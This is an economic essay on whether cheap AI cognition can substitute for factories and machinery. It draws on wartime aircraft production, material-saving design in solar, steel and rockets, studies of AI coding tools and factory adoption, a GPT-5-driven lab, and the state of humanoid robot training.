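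Existing capacity limited production less than the term "constrained" suggests. At the end of 1942, the median plant ran at 52 per cent of its round-the-clock potential, or about 87 full hours out of the 168 in a week. Even the busiest plants had slack at night, so their main shortage may have been workers or good organisation. Longer hours do not fully explain the rise in productivity, which surged in 1943 while plant use fell. Ilzetzki adjusts his estimates for changes in plant use.

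The comparison between busy and less busy plants is weaker evidence than the finding on orders because the government did not choose at random which plants would be busy. Busy plants tended to be older, although the result holds after adjusting for age. Busy plants did not improve faster than the others over the whole war. Tight capacity seems to have made plants respond more strongly to extra orders, but less busy plants also found ways to improve.

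### How the plants raised output

The biggest change was from building each aircraft almost by hand to making standard parts and assembling them on a line. Ilzetzki's team searched newspapers and company reports for new mass-production methods and found them at nearly half of the plants. Plants that had produced more were more likely to adopt these methods later, but only if they had been busy at the start. This supports the idea that managers changed methods when they had to, although newspapers may have covered the best-known factories more.

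Output per worker at Boeing's crowded Seattle plant, one of the busiest, rose to about 3.4 times its initial level between Pearl Harbor and the end of the war. Managers abolished the central store for finished parts and kept only eight to ten days' supply in small bins near the line. They also divided the aircraft into more sections so that more people could work on it at once without getting in each other's way. Capital per worker grew by 60 per cent, but with the usual one-third weight on capital, that explains a gain of only about 17 per cent. Better organisation was clearly a large part of the remaining gain, though some of it may have come from other changes.

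The plant did this while its workforce was becoming less skilled, as experienced craftsmen had joined the forces or become supervisors. At Santa Monica, the aircraft maker Douglas introduced three-dimensional cutaway drawings that workers could follow without much training. Shulman's idea of an AI guiding untrained workers through a headset is a far more ambitious version of the same approach.

Other measures relied on capacity elsewhere. The typical aircraft plant sent 10 per cent of its work to smaller plants before Pearl Harbor and about 30 per cent later. Busy plants sent out more work when they received new orders, while the others hardly changed. The size of this effect is doubtful, though, because in the working paper a 1 per cent rise in orders increased the share of work sent out by ten percentage points, half of the increase over the entire war. In any case, outsourcing spreads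 work over more buildings and workers, so a country with none to spare could not copy it.

Plants also tried to keep workers on the job. Absence took up about 5 to 7 per cent of working hours in 1943, so companies paid for nurseries, ran buses and gave prizes for perfect attendance. When orders rose, absence increased less at plants where people already worked long hours, possibly because of these efforts. But better attendance would not help a factory that was short of machines.

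### What the industry could draw on

American industry had a large stock of factories, machinery and know-how to convert to war production. Carmakers stopped making civilian cars in early 1942 and turned to military work. Many of the aircraft industry's new methods came from them. Mass production was decades old, so the aircraft plants were largely catching up with other factories. A modern plant that already has assembly lines and computer scheduling may have less to gain than they did, unless AI can find methods no industry yet uses.

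War plants were also converted to civilian production. The blog post *Guns and Ice Cream* points out that American civilian output rose by about a third in 1946, which must have involved such conversions. An economy that can convert factories in both directions may have too few arms factories but still have enough civilian ones to convert.

The United States also built a lot of new factory space. Ilzetzki finds that floor space in use rose about nine months after spending on buildings. That was fast enough to matter during the war, and far faster than new rare-earth plants were built after 2010. But America had builders, steel and machine tools, and enemy bombers couldn't reach its factories.

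Guaranteed orders justified investing in methods that would have been too expensive for small batches. But the government usually paid a plant's costs plus a fixed fee, which gave managers little financial reason to save labour. Costs might therefore have fallen even further under other contracts. Commenting on an early draft of Ilzetzki's paper, Chodorow-Reich (2021) writes in *Discussion* that very tight labour markets are rare, which makes it hard to test whether peacetime firms would respond in the same way.

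People did all the thinking, and many of them worked on the shop floor, where they could see a badly placed bin or a part that did not fit. AI could probably have produced the drawings and schedules much faster, but the wartime records, like the estimates of σ, cannot show how much output almost unlimited planning would have added.

### German jets

Germany had excellent engineers but could not match the Allies' production. Its Messerschmitt 262, the first jet fighter to see combat, was much faster than the piston-engined fighters it met. German factories completed about 1,400, but only a few hundred fought. The United States alone made about 96,000 aircraft of all kinds in 1944.

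Germany's jet engines were partly an attempt to get round shortages. In *Making Jet Engines in World War II* (2016), the historian Hermione Giffard argues that Germany mass-produced them because they took less skilled labour and fewer scarce materials than advanced piston engines. The engine maker Junkers was short of nickel and chromium, so it made many of the hottest parts from coated ordinary steel. The engines worked but typically lasted only 10 to 25 hours. At 25 hours, a twin-engine fighter would use up eight engines in 100 hours of flying, so the design saved scarce metal on each engine but required many more engines.

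Jets could also burn a cheaper fuel than high-octane petrol, but pilots still had to train in aircraft that used petrol. Synthetic-fuel plants' output of aviation petrol fell from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 in September, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* (1945). More engineering might have produced a longer-lasting engine, but the air force would still have lacked the fuel to train enough pilots to fly the jets it had. Labour was short too. Foreigners, most of them forced labourers, made up about a quarter of Germany's workforce in the summer of 1944, by the historian Ulrich Herbert's count in *Hitler's Foreign Workers* (1997).

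## Design changes that cut material and plant since 1950

Junkers had only a few years to design a jet engine around its metal shortages. In peacetime, engineers have had decades to make products with less material, and several industries have good records of the results. Using less material does not always save machines or labour. A thinner drinks can takes less aluminium, but the presses that shape it still make as many strokes. A country short of factories is helped most by savings that get more output from the same plant.

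### Silicon in solar panels

To make a solar panel, a manufacturer grows a block of very pure silicon, saws it into thin wafers, turns each wafer into a cell and assembles the cells behind glass. The silicon needed for each watt of a panel's peak output fell from about 16 grams in 2004 to about 2 grams in 2024, according to Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report* (2025), a survey by a German solar research institute. That is an average fall of almost 10 per cent a year.

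The decline began well before 2004. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) gives figures for typical panels in three different years. In the table below, silicon per watt is the paper's silicon cost per watt divided by the price of silicon.

| | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer thickness (thousandths of a millimetre) | 500 | 300 | 180 |
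| Share of silicon that ends up in the wafer | 20% | 36% | 45% |
| Share of sunlight turned into electricity | 8% | 13% | 15.2% |
| Share of production good enough to sell | 75% | 86% | 95% |
| Silicon per watt | 86 g | 16 g | 5 g |
| Yearly output of a typical plant | 1 MW | 13 MW | 1,000 MW |

Between 1980 and 2012, the silicon needed per watt of solar panels fell roughly fifteenfold. Thinner wafers cut it by a factor of 2.8, less waste by 2.3, higher efficiency by 1.9 and fewer rejects by 1.3.

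Higher efficiency also saved machines and labour. A production line that makes the same area of panels at 15.2 per cent efficiency instead of 8 per cent turns out 1.9 times as many watts, so the glass, floor space and machine time needed for each watt fall by nearly half. Philipps and Warmuth (2026), in *Photovoltaics Report*, the next edition of the Fraunhofer survey, put the efficiency of commercial silicon panels at just under 25 per cent, up from about 17 per cent ten years earlier. The same area now produces about 45 per cent more power, although the newer cell types also needed new production equipment.

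### Research and bigger plants

Kavlak and colleagues also analysed why the cost of solar panels fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. Higher efficiency accounts for 23 per cent of the fall, cheaper materials other than silicon for 21 per cent, a lower silicon price for 16 per cent and using less silicon for 14 per cent. Larger wafers and larger plants account for 11 per cent each, and fewer rejects for 7 per cent. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent because a small unexplained cost increase offset part of the savings.

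They then traced each change to the kind of activity behind it. They attribute 59 per cent of the fall in cost to research and development, 22 per cent to economies of scale and only 7 per cent to learning by doing, meaning small improvements from routine production. Experience accounted for about half of the gains in the wartime records, but "experience" there included research and new machines, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict.

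The figure of 59 per cent overstates how much thought contributed, because Kavlak and colleagues count as research anything that needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, which includes a great deal of physical testing. They also had to use judgement in assigning the changes. For instance, they credit half of the saving on other materials to research and half to scale. Because nearly 90 per cent of the fall in cost, measured in dollars, came before 2001, the overall percentages mostly describe the early years. Larger plants account for 36 per cent of the fall from 2001 to 2012, compared with 8 per cent before.

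The study combines labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment into one category of cost, so we cannot tell how much of the saving was in machines. These costs together fell from $9.01 to $0.38 per watt. To estimate the effect of plant size on them, Kavlak and colleagues use the formula

cost per panel = constant × (panels made per year)^(−0.27)

A typical plant in 2012 made about 195 times as many panels a year as one in 1980. By this formula, the larger size cut these costs by 76 per cent per panel, but the whole plant cost about 47 times as much to equip and run. These figures are approximate because the exponent comes from a 1997 comparison of two plant sizes. Still, much of the later saving seems to have been available only to producers that could build very large factories, which would be difficult for a country short of physical capital.

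The countries with the best solar research did not necessarily end up with the factories. Germany has one of the leading solar laboratories, Fraunhofer ISE, but now makes few panels. China makes about 80 per cent of the world's panels and more than 95 per cent of the silicon blocks and wafers. Research results and production equipment crossed borders easily, so better design did not make up for a lack of factories when competitors could use the same designs.

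### Where the solar savings slow down

ITRPV (2026), the solar industry's technology roadmap, forecasts that silicon per wafer will fall by only about 26 per cent over the next ten years, or 3 per cent a year. Factories have already made some of the easiest savings. In 2012 sawing wasted about half of the silicon. Factories have since switched to saws with diamond-coated wire, which make a cut 49 thousandths of a millimetre wide, about a third of the thickness of the wafer. Thinner wafers would save more silicon, but they bend and are harder to handle. Forming wafers without sawing would avoid the sawing waste, but the roadmap forecasts that this method will have less than 1 per cent of the market in 2036.

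These forecasts may be too cautious, as wafers have thinned faster since 2020 than an earlier edition of the roadmap predicted. Efficiency has a firmer limit, because an ordinary silicon cell cannot turn more than about 29 per cent of sunlight into electricity. The industry hopes to pass that limit by adding a layer of a second material, which would again require new equipment.

As silicon use fell, silver became a more serious concern. Manufacturers print fine silver lines on cells to carry the current. Fraunhofer ISE's *Silicon Heterojunction Solar Cells Realized with Record Savings in Silver* describes cells made with 1.4 milligrams of silver per watt, about a tenth of the industrial standard. The researchers used less silver on the front and replaced the silver on the back with copper. This is still a laboratory result, and the experience with silicon suggests that it could take years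 to spread through the industry.

### Steel from smaller works

Steel is a better test of whether a new process can reduce the plant needed. A traditional integrated steelworks makes iron from ore, coke and limestone in a blast furnace, then turns the iron into steel in a second furnace. A minimill skips the blast furnace and melts scrap in an electric arc furnace. It can operate efficiently at about a tenth of the size of an integrated steelworks.

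*Reallocation and Technology* (Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2013; journal version 2015) used census records on American steel plants from 1963 to 2002 to measure the effect of minimills. Between 1960 and 2000 the industry's workforce fell from 500,000 to 100,000, while production fell only from 130 million to 110 million tons. Output per worker therefore rose from 260 to 1,100 tons a year. The industry also used less capital, but its use of materials closely followed output, so it saved little material per ton.

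Minimills are less capital-intensive than integrated works, and their return on capital was about 18 per cent higher. The minimill that the steelmaker Nucor opened at Crawfordsville, Indiana, in 1989 cost roughly $270 million for about 800,000 tons of yearly capacity, or some $340 per ton. By the usual estimates, a new integrated works would have cost several times as much per ton.

The replacement of integrated works by minimills accounts for about a third of the steel industry's growth in total factor productivity, and the minimills' own improvement brings the share to almost half. Much of the rest came from competition, which forced the least productive integrated works to close. Such closures raise average productivity but do not help a country that needs all its steelworks.

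The change was also slow. Minimills made 24 per cent of America's hot-rolled bar in 1977 and 81 per cent in 2002. Sheet steel, which cars and appliances need, requires higher quality, and in 1997 minimills still made only about 15 per cent of it. Crawfordsville was the first minimill to make sheet by casting thin slabs, a method that its German equipment supplier had already tested on a pilot machine. By 2002 the surviving integrated works had, on average, caught up with the minimills in overall productivity, though minimills remained smaller.

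Minimills could do without blast furnaces partly because America had plenty of old steel. Scrap comes from rails, buildings and appliances, most of them made from iron originally smelted in a blast furnace. A country without much scrap can feed a minimill with iron made directly from ore, but this has usually cost more and requires a separate plant. The minimill therefore saves physical capital most easily in a country that already had a large steel industry.

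### Cans, cars and rocket engines

A drinks can has to hold gas under pressure and survive stacking, so designers soon approach a limit on how light they can make it. Hosford and Duncan (1994), in *The Aluminum Beverage Can*, put its weight at about 19 grams in the 1960s and 14 grams in the early 1990s. Vaclav Smil's *Making the Modern World* (2013) gives a weight of just under 13 grams for 2011. Much of the saving came from thinner walls and a narrower neck, which allowed a smaller lid but required new shaping tools. The same amount of aluminium now makes nearly 50% more cans, but most of that gain took about 30 years and little has followed since.

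Tesla's large castings save assembly work and machines. For the rear of its Model Y, first sold in 2020, Tesla replaced about 70 stamped and welded parts with one or two aluminium castings. A teardown can confirm the part count, but the claim that the castings also made hundreds of robots unnecessary comes from Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. Tesla also had to buy some of the largest casting presses ever made, so the change partly replaced many small machines with a few very big ones.

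The moulds for such castings are expensive and slow to alter. Reuters (2023) reported in *Tesla reinvents carmaking with quiet breakthrough* that Tesla tested designs in moulds of printed sand, which took two to three months instead of the six months to a year needed with metal prototypes. Tesla still ran physical trials, but saved time by making them cheaper. It hoped to cast almost the whole underbody in one piece, but Reuters reported in 2024 that Tesla had dropped the plan and would continue to use separate front and rear castings.

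SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has also simplified its Raptor engine. By SpaceX's own figures, the first version had a thrust of 185 tonnes and weighed 3.6 tonnes with its supporting equipment, while the third, presented in 2024, had a thrust of 280 tonnes and weighed 1.7 tonnes. Thrust per tonne of hardware tripled in about five years. Engineers moved pipes and wiring inside the engine's metal parts, some of which they 3D printed, and removed the need for a separate heat shield. If these figures are right, this is the fastest saving of the cases here, but it took many trials. SpaceX has built and fired hundreds of engines, and each flight of its Starship rocket uses 39.

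### Whether savings reduce total use

These design changes did not necessarily reduce the industries' total use of material. Yearly production of solar panels grew 14-fold in the decade to 2024, while silicon per watt probably fell by about two-thirds. Total silicon use therefore grew about fivefold, to roughly 1.4 million tonnes a year.

This increase is an example of the rebound effect. When a product needs less material, it usually becomes cheaper, so people buy more of it. The economist William Stanley Jevons described the extreme case in 1865, arguing that more efficient engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

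Magee and Devezas (2016), in *A Simple Extension of Dematerialization Theory* (published in a journal in 2017), tested whether technical progress had reduced the total use of various materials and products. If progress lowers the price and the material needed for each unit at the same rate k, their approach gives a simple rule:

growth of total use = population growth + a × growth of income per person + (b − 1) × k

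Here a is the percentage by which demand rises when incomes rise by 1 per cent, and b is the percentage by which it rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. Suppose k is 10 per cent a year and growing population and incomes add 3 per cent a year to demand. Total use then falls only if b is below 0.7. If b is above 1, faster progress makes total use grow faster.

Magee and Devezas found no fall in total material use in any of their 57 cases. MIT's *Technological progress alone won't stem resource use* lists hard disk drives, transistors, wind energy and solar panels among them. This is strong evidence against the claim that better design alone will reduce the world's material use. However, subsidies also increased demand for solar panels, so lower prices do not explain all of that growth.

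The rebound matters less for a country with a fixed supply of material, because lower prices cannot increase how much it uses. If it can get only 1,000 tonnes of silicon a year, cutting the requirement from 16 grams per watt to 2 lets it build eight times as much solar capacity. But if more silicon is available, the same saving can create a need for more factories, as it did in China.

Magee and Devezas leave out the possibilities that one technology replaces another and that the structure of the economy changes. Both happened in Britain during the Industrial Revolution.

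### How Britain came to depend less on land

Before industrialisation, land supplied food, fibre, firewood and fodder for working animals, and its area was fixed. As such an economy grows, land becomes scarcer and rents should rise sharply. After 1750 Britain's population, wages and capital all grew quickly, yet land rents stayed nearly flat. *Explosive growth from substitution*, a forum post on AI and economic growth, argues from this that land had become less important to production.

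The finding comes from Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), who estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870 in *When Did Growth Begin?* They attribute much of the faster growth during the Industrial Revolution to the declining importance of land, not to a faster rise in productivity. The reasoning is easy to follow because

land's share of income = rent per acre × number of acres / total income

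If rents and acreage stay the same while total income triples, land's share of income falls by two-thirds. At σ = 1, that share also determines how much a shortage of land holds back growth. Doubling every other input raises output by 41 per cent when land receives half of income, and by 87 per cent when it receives a tenth.

The forum post calls coal and steam the "obvious explanation", and there is good evidence that coal mattered. The historian E. A. Wrigley calculated in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010) that by 1850, replacing the heat from coal would have taken about 48 million acres of woodland, more land than England and Wales contain. But we cannot tell from rents and income how much of the change was due to coal. Britain also used other countries' land by importing cotton and increasing amounts of food.

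The post compares land in Britain's past with human labour today, and suggests that growth could accelerate in a similar way if AI replaced workers. The comparison works less well for missing factories. Britain used physical capital, such as mines, engines, canals and mills, to replace much of what land had supplied. In a country short of physical capital, AI would need to replace that kind of input instead. However, such a country could build more factories, an advantage Britain lacked because it could not make much more land.

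## Studies of AI in firms, laboratories and factories

People did nearly all the thinking in the cases so far. In the past few years, some firms have been able to buy large amounts of AI cognition while their staff, equipment and customers stayed much the same. The best records come from software, which needs little equipment beyond computers. If cheap AI cognition does not raise output in proportion even in software, missing factories cannot be the only obstacle.

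### From code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It covers autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, AI agents that edit files while the developer watches, and AI agents that work alone and hand over the result for review. The table shows the increase in each measure of output about five to seven months after a developer adopted a tool.

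| Measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Agents working alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 10% | 20% | none | 30% |

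Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because people who appear not to use AI may be using it privately. They also tested two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits, but adopters of the other made 23 per cent more commits. A small part of the AI effect may therefore be due to people taking up new tools when they are about to work harder.

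The sum of 179 per cent combines estimates from different developers in different years, and it gives a hobbyist's percentage gain the same weight as a professional's. For the most active quarter of developers, who make most of the commits, the three gains total only about 90 per cent. The estimate for releases is less certain. It covers only developers who had recently released something, and agents working alone cannot publish a release. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made 29 per cent more releases, but the effect was close to zero for two other agents.

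To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues model software as a chain of steps, each combining the previous step's output with human effort through a CES formula. They fit the model to autocomplete alone because it helps only with the first step, writing code. The best fit has a σ of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75 on the incoming work. If the previous step's output rises by a factor A, the next step's rises by

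(0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.3. Applying the formula five times, once for each later step, gives a 9.1 per cent increase in releases, close to the measured 10 per cent. In this model, even unlimited code would increase releases by only 9.4 per cent, so autocomplete has already achieved nearly all the gain possible from writing code faster.

This σ describes substitution between code and human effort, so it does not measure how well AI replaces machines. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised. It assumes that σ is the same at every step and that developers do not spend the time they save on later steps. Supervised agents raised the number of commits and pull requests by much more than the model predicts from their effect on code alone. Agents working alone clearly exceeded the prediction only for pull requests, which they can create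 themselves. Both results fit the idea that the newer tools also help directly with later steps. The limit therefore moves as AI takes over more of the steps.

### Who checks the work

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the firm's developers until April 2026, when the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

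Some of this growth had causes other than AI. In their main estimate, He and colleagues compare developers with their own earlier output and with other developers at the firm in the same month, and attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Two stricter methods give increases of 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly different from zero, although He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The firm did not limit spending on AI tools, so most companies would probably gain less.

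The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so there were twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The firm dealt with this mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, so quality does not seem to have fallen suddenly, but this measure would miss faults that take longer to appear.

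Automatic checks can miss some faults. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) mentions a physicist supervising a coding agent who found an invalid physical calculation in code that had passed its numerical tests. In a factory, a mistake like this could ruin parts or damage a machine.

Between July 2025 and April 2026, the firm's monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. The typical pull request also got larger, so this comparison somewhat understates the return, but the extra spending still seems to have brought sharply diminishing returns.

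Customer demand can be the next limit. Developers were adding about 100,000 new apps a month to Apple's App Store by April 2026, according to Demirer and colleagues, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 before 2025. Yet each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than earlier months' apps had. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no time for more apps. An army short of shells already has demand for more, so the flat demand for apps is weak evidence about military production.

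### AI in American manufacturing plants

The best evidence from factories uses older data. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary paper, draws on Census Bureau surveys of AI use in 2017 and 2021. Industrial AI then meant systems such as cameras that spot defects and software that predicts breakdowns. About 23 per cent of plants used some AI in 2021.

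Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with 1.3 per cent lower total factor productivity, after adjustment for size, age, other technology and many other factors. McElheran and colleagues also tried to isolate AI's effect by using differences in whether a lack of AI skills had kept plants from adopting it, and estimated a productivity loss of about 44 per cent. They regard that figure as specific to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on having those skills, and it is too large to use as a general estimate.

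Early adopters later grew faster on average. Among younger plants, an extra standard deviation of AI use was associated with about 2 per cent more growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. MIT Sloan reports that adopters also tended to gain market share. These results cover only businesses that survived, so they probably somewhat overstate the benefits of adoption. The data also do not show when a typical plant recovered its early losses.

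McElheran and colleagues found signs of disruption at plants that adopted AI. These plants held more half-finished goods, cut staff and bought more industrial robots. Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well. Such practices include regular reviews of performance figures. Learning can also reduce output, because an AI system that tunes a production line by trying new settings will try some that are worse than the old ones.

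The most relevant finding here is that adopters bought more robots. They should have needed less equipment if AI mainly made up for a lack of it. However, many of the robots may have replaced workers, so the purchases do not measure σ between AI and physical capital. The later gains were also small compared with the tenfold increase that Davidson and Hadshar expect from AI-directed labour. Their estimate assumes far more capable AI than these plants had, so the survey does not refute it.

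China's industry ministry reports much larger gains. It claimed in 2025 that its leading smart factories had raised production efficiency by about a fifth and halved their defect rates. But these factories earned their status partly through good results, and the ministry gave no comparison with similar plants that had not adopted the technology. New machines could also account for much of the improvement.

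### A laboratory directed by GPT-5

In a laboratory, AI can choose experiments and automated equipment can carry them out. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced that they had used this approach to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals instead of in living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the work in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 proposed recipes, and software rejected any that the laboratory could not make. Robotic equipment mixed the rest, left them to react for about 20 hours and measured the protein. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round.

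Over six months and six rounds, the laboratory tested 29,527 different recipes. R&D World reports 36,000 experiments, which may include repeated recipes. The best recipe made a standard test protein for $422 per gram, 40 per cent less than the $698 implied by another team's published results. The mixture cost about 23 per cent less per litre and yielded 27 per cent more protein.

Most of the saving came from needing less cell extract and DNA per gram of protein. These two ingredients had made up over 90 per cent of the cost. The new recipe reduced the extract from 30 to 25 per cent of the mixture and used about 40 per cent less DNA. AI therefore reduced the need for expensive materials, much as engineers reduced the silicon needed in solar panels.

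GPT-5's own contribution is harder to judge. Ginkgo's staff prepared and loaded the ingredients, changed solutions that the machines could not dispense accurately, and bought some of the extra chemicals GPT-5 suggested. Before the fourth round they also switched to a different DNA template, improved the cell extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the other team's paper. Results then improved sharply, but nobody can separate the effects of these changes. Smith and colleagues report no test of how well human scientists or ordinary optimisation software would do with the same equipment.

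The result may also be hard to transfer. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant. The $422 figure comes from tests that staff ran by hand in small tubes. In the plates that the robots used for the main search, the same recipe yielded only a tenth as much protein per litre, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture. The work also covered only one protein.

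OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that the bottleneck in much of biology is iteration, the cycle of running an experiment and deciding what to try next, and that autonomous laboratories remove it. They do so partly by adding physical capital. GPT-5 could test so many recipes because Ginkgo already had the robots, dispensers and incubators. Even so, the project averaged one round a month, although each reaction took less than a day. Some reactions ran longer than planned because the laboratory was busy. A country with the same AI but no such laboratory could have designed the recipes but not tested them at that rate.

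### American factory investment during the AI boom

In the CES formula, more AI makes an additional factory more valuable at any σ, so cheap AI should eventually encourage factory building. American figures do not yet show a clear effect. Spending on factory construction roughly tripled between 2021 and 2024, according to Census Bureau data, but much of the increase went into government-subsidised plants for chips and other electronics. Spending fell in 2025, although the AI boom continued.

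The fall does not show that AI is replacing factories. Several large subsidised projects had passed their most expensive stage, and high interest rates and uncertainty over tariffs discouraged new ones. Construction figures also leave out most of the machinery inside buildings, so they barely change when a manufacturer fills an existing hall with new machine tools. About a quarter of American manufacturing capacity was unused in 2026, so many firms could raise output without building anything.

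## Robots as the way AI does physical work

A factory with spare capacity still needs someone to lift, fit and fasten the parts. AI can do this only through people, as in Shulman's idea of a worker with a headset, or through robots. The most publicised robots are humanoids, which have roughly human bodies and can in principle use tools and workplaces designed for people.

### How much work a robot supplies

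The number of robots in a country is a poor measure of how much work they can do. A rough conversion is

robot labour = robots × hours a day × speed relative to a person × share of the work done reliably

Suppose a country has 100,000 humanoids that run for 20 hours a day at half human speed. Before deductions for failures and unsuitable tasks, they supply a million worker-hours a day. That is 125,000 eight-hour shifts, equal to about 1 per cent of the American manufacturing workforce. The founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, has claimed roughly that speed for humanoids in Chinese factories, according to *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a German institute that studies China. At a fifth of human speed, the same robots would supply 50,000 shifts.

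Even a low failure rate can use up much of the labour that robots save, because people have to fix the failures. Suppose 100 robots work at half human speed, each attempting one task a minute, and each failure takes a person five minutes to fix. The robots do the work of 50 people. If 5 per cent of attempts fail, the factory needs 25 people to fix the failures, so it saves 25 workers. If only 1 per cent fail, it needs five people and saves 45.

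### From camera images to movement

Most new robot software starts from a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text from the internet. Engineers train it further on recordings of robots at work until it can produce movements. The result is called a vision-language-action model. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) survey 89 works, most of them on these models.

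Suppose a robot in the drone workshop receives the instruction "put the motor in the tray". The model uses this instruction, the current camera images and the positions of the robot's joints to produce a short sequence of movement commands, perhaps 50 for the next second. The robot carries them out, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats. Planning in short sequences lets a model that runs only a few times a second control motors that need dozens of commands per second. It also makes small errors less likely to build up.

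Google DeepMind's RT-2, the first model of this kind, treated movements like words. It divided each direction of movement into steps and chose among them one at a time, which is slow and too coarse for delicate work. Many newer models begin with random numbers and refine them over several passes into one smooth movement. Others use a slow model to choose the next subtask and a faster one to carry it out. Google DeepMind's latest model, announced in November (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*), is still a vision-language-action model.

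Most of these models use only what the robot senses at that moment. A robot that has just tightened a bolt may have no record of doing it, which makes long assembly jobs harder.

### Where the training data come from

Language models could learn from existing text, but there were hardly any recordings of robots at work, so companies have to make them. Usually a person steers the robot by remote control while sensors record every movement. At a $29 million centre in Wuhan, graduates guide humanoid robots through serving buns, wiping tables and folding clothes. According to a manager there, one action may need tens of thousands of repetitions (Emirates 24/7, *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race*).

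The industry has roughly 500,000 hours of good training data but needs 100 million, according to estimates that the analyst Poe Zhao cited in an August 2026 Reuters investigation, republished by SigmaLive as *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job*. The 100 million figure is a guess, since nobody knows how much data will be enough. A base in Beijing with over 100 humanoids produced nearly 20,000 hours of data in less than half a year, according to Yicai Global's *Over 100 Androids Train for Precision Tasks*. At that rate, about 400 hours per robot a year, 100,000 robots would take two and a half years to close the gap and need at least 20,000 full-time trainers.

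Robert Wu, a technology investor in Shanghai, told Reuters that China has to overproduce robots at first because only a large number of them can collect the data needed for better models. His argument is a strong case for Zhang's view that physical capital produces intelligence.

Training data for robots can also come from people. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 model learned from 20,000 hours of video filmed from the viewpoint of people doing tasks. In September 2026 the Californian company Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that were new to its humanoid robots, which had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. The robots finished the whole task in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). These are the company's own results, but they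 suggest that a country with few robots can make up for some of the missing data by recording its people.

### Why hands lag behind language

Handling objects is difficult partly because small physical differences matter. *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (People's Daily Online, 2026) explains that a robot separating two pieces of fabric must grip hard enough to hold the cloth without distorting it. Camera images reveal little about these forces. Jia Baoxiong, a researcher in Beijing, told Reuters that the problem had narrowed from the last ten centimetres of a movement to the last centimetre or even millimetre.

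Mistakes also accumulate. If a job has 20 steps and the robot gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it finishes the whole job without error 82 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, that falls to 36 per cent. Physical mistakes are harder to undo than mistakes in a chatbot's text, because a robot that bends a part needs a new one.

A robot may also fail when its surroundings change slightly. Robot models are usually more sensitive to a different camera angle or starting position than to new lighting or backgrounds, according to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026). High scores on fixed tests can hide this weakness. The model OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1 per cent on LIBERO, a standard set of tasks for robot models. But Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some models with nearly perfect scores fail after small changes to the scene.

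### What robots managed in 2026

Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, has published some of the most useful results because they include work for paying customers. In February 2026 it reported that its π0.6 model ran a laundry-folding robot without help 92 per cent of the time and packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse (Robohorizon, *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials*, 2026). If 92 per cent refers to working time, the robot needed about 38 minutes of help in an eight-hour shift. One person could look after a dozen such robots, but only if no two needed help at once. One customer quoted by Physical Intelligence keeps a team that steps in remotely.

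The company's next model, π0.7, folded T-shirts with a pair of industrial arms and succeeded 80 per cent of the time, even though it had not been trained on folding by that type of robot. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* also reports that π0.7 matched earlier specialised models at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. A skill learned on one machine can carry over to another, which makes the data from each robot more valuable, but an 80 per cent success rate is far too low for most production lines.

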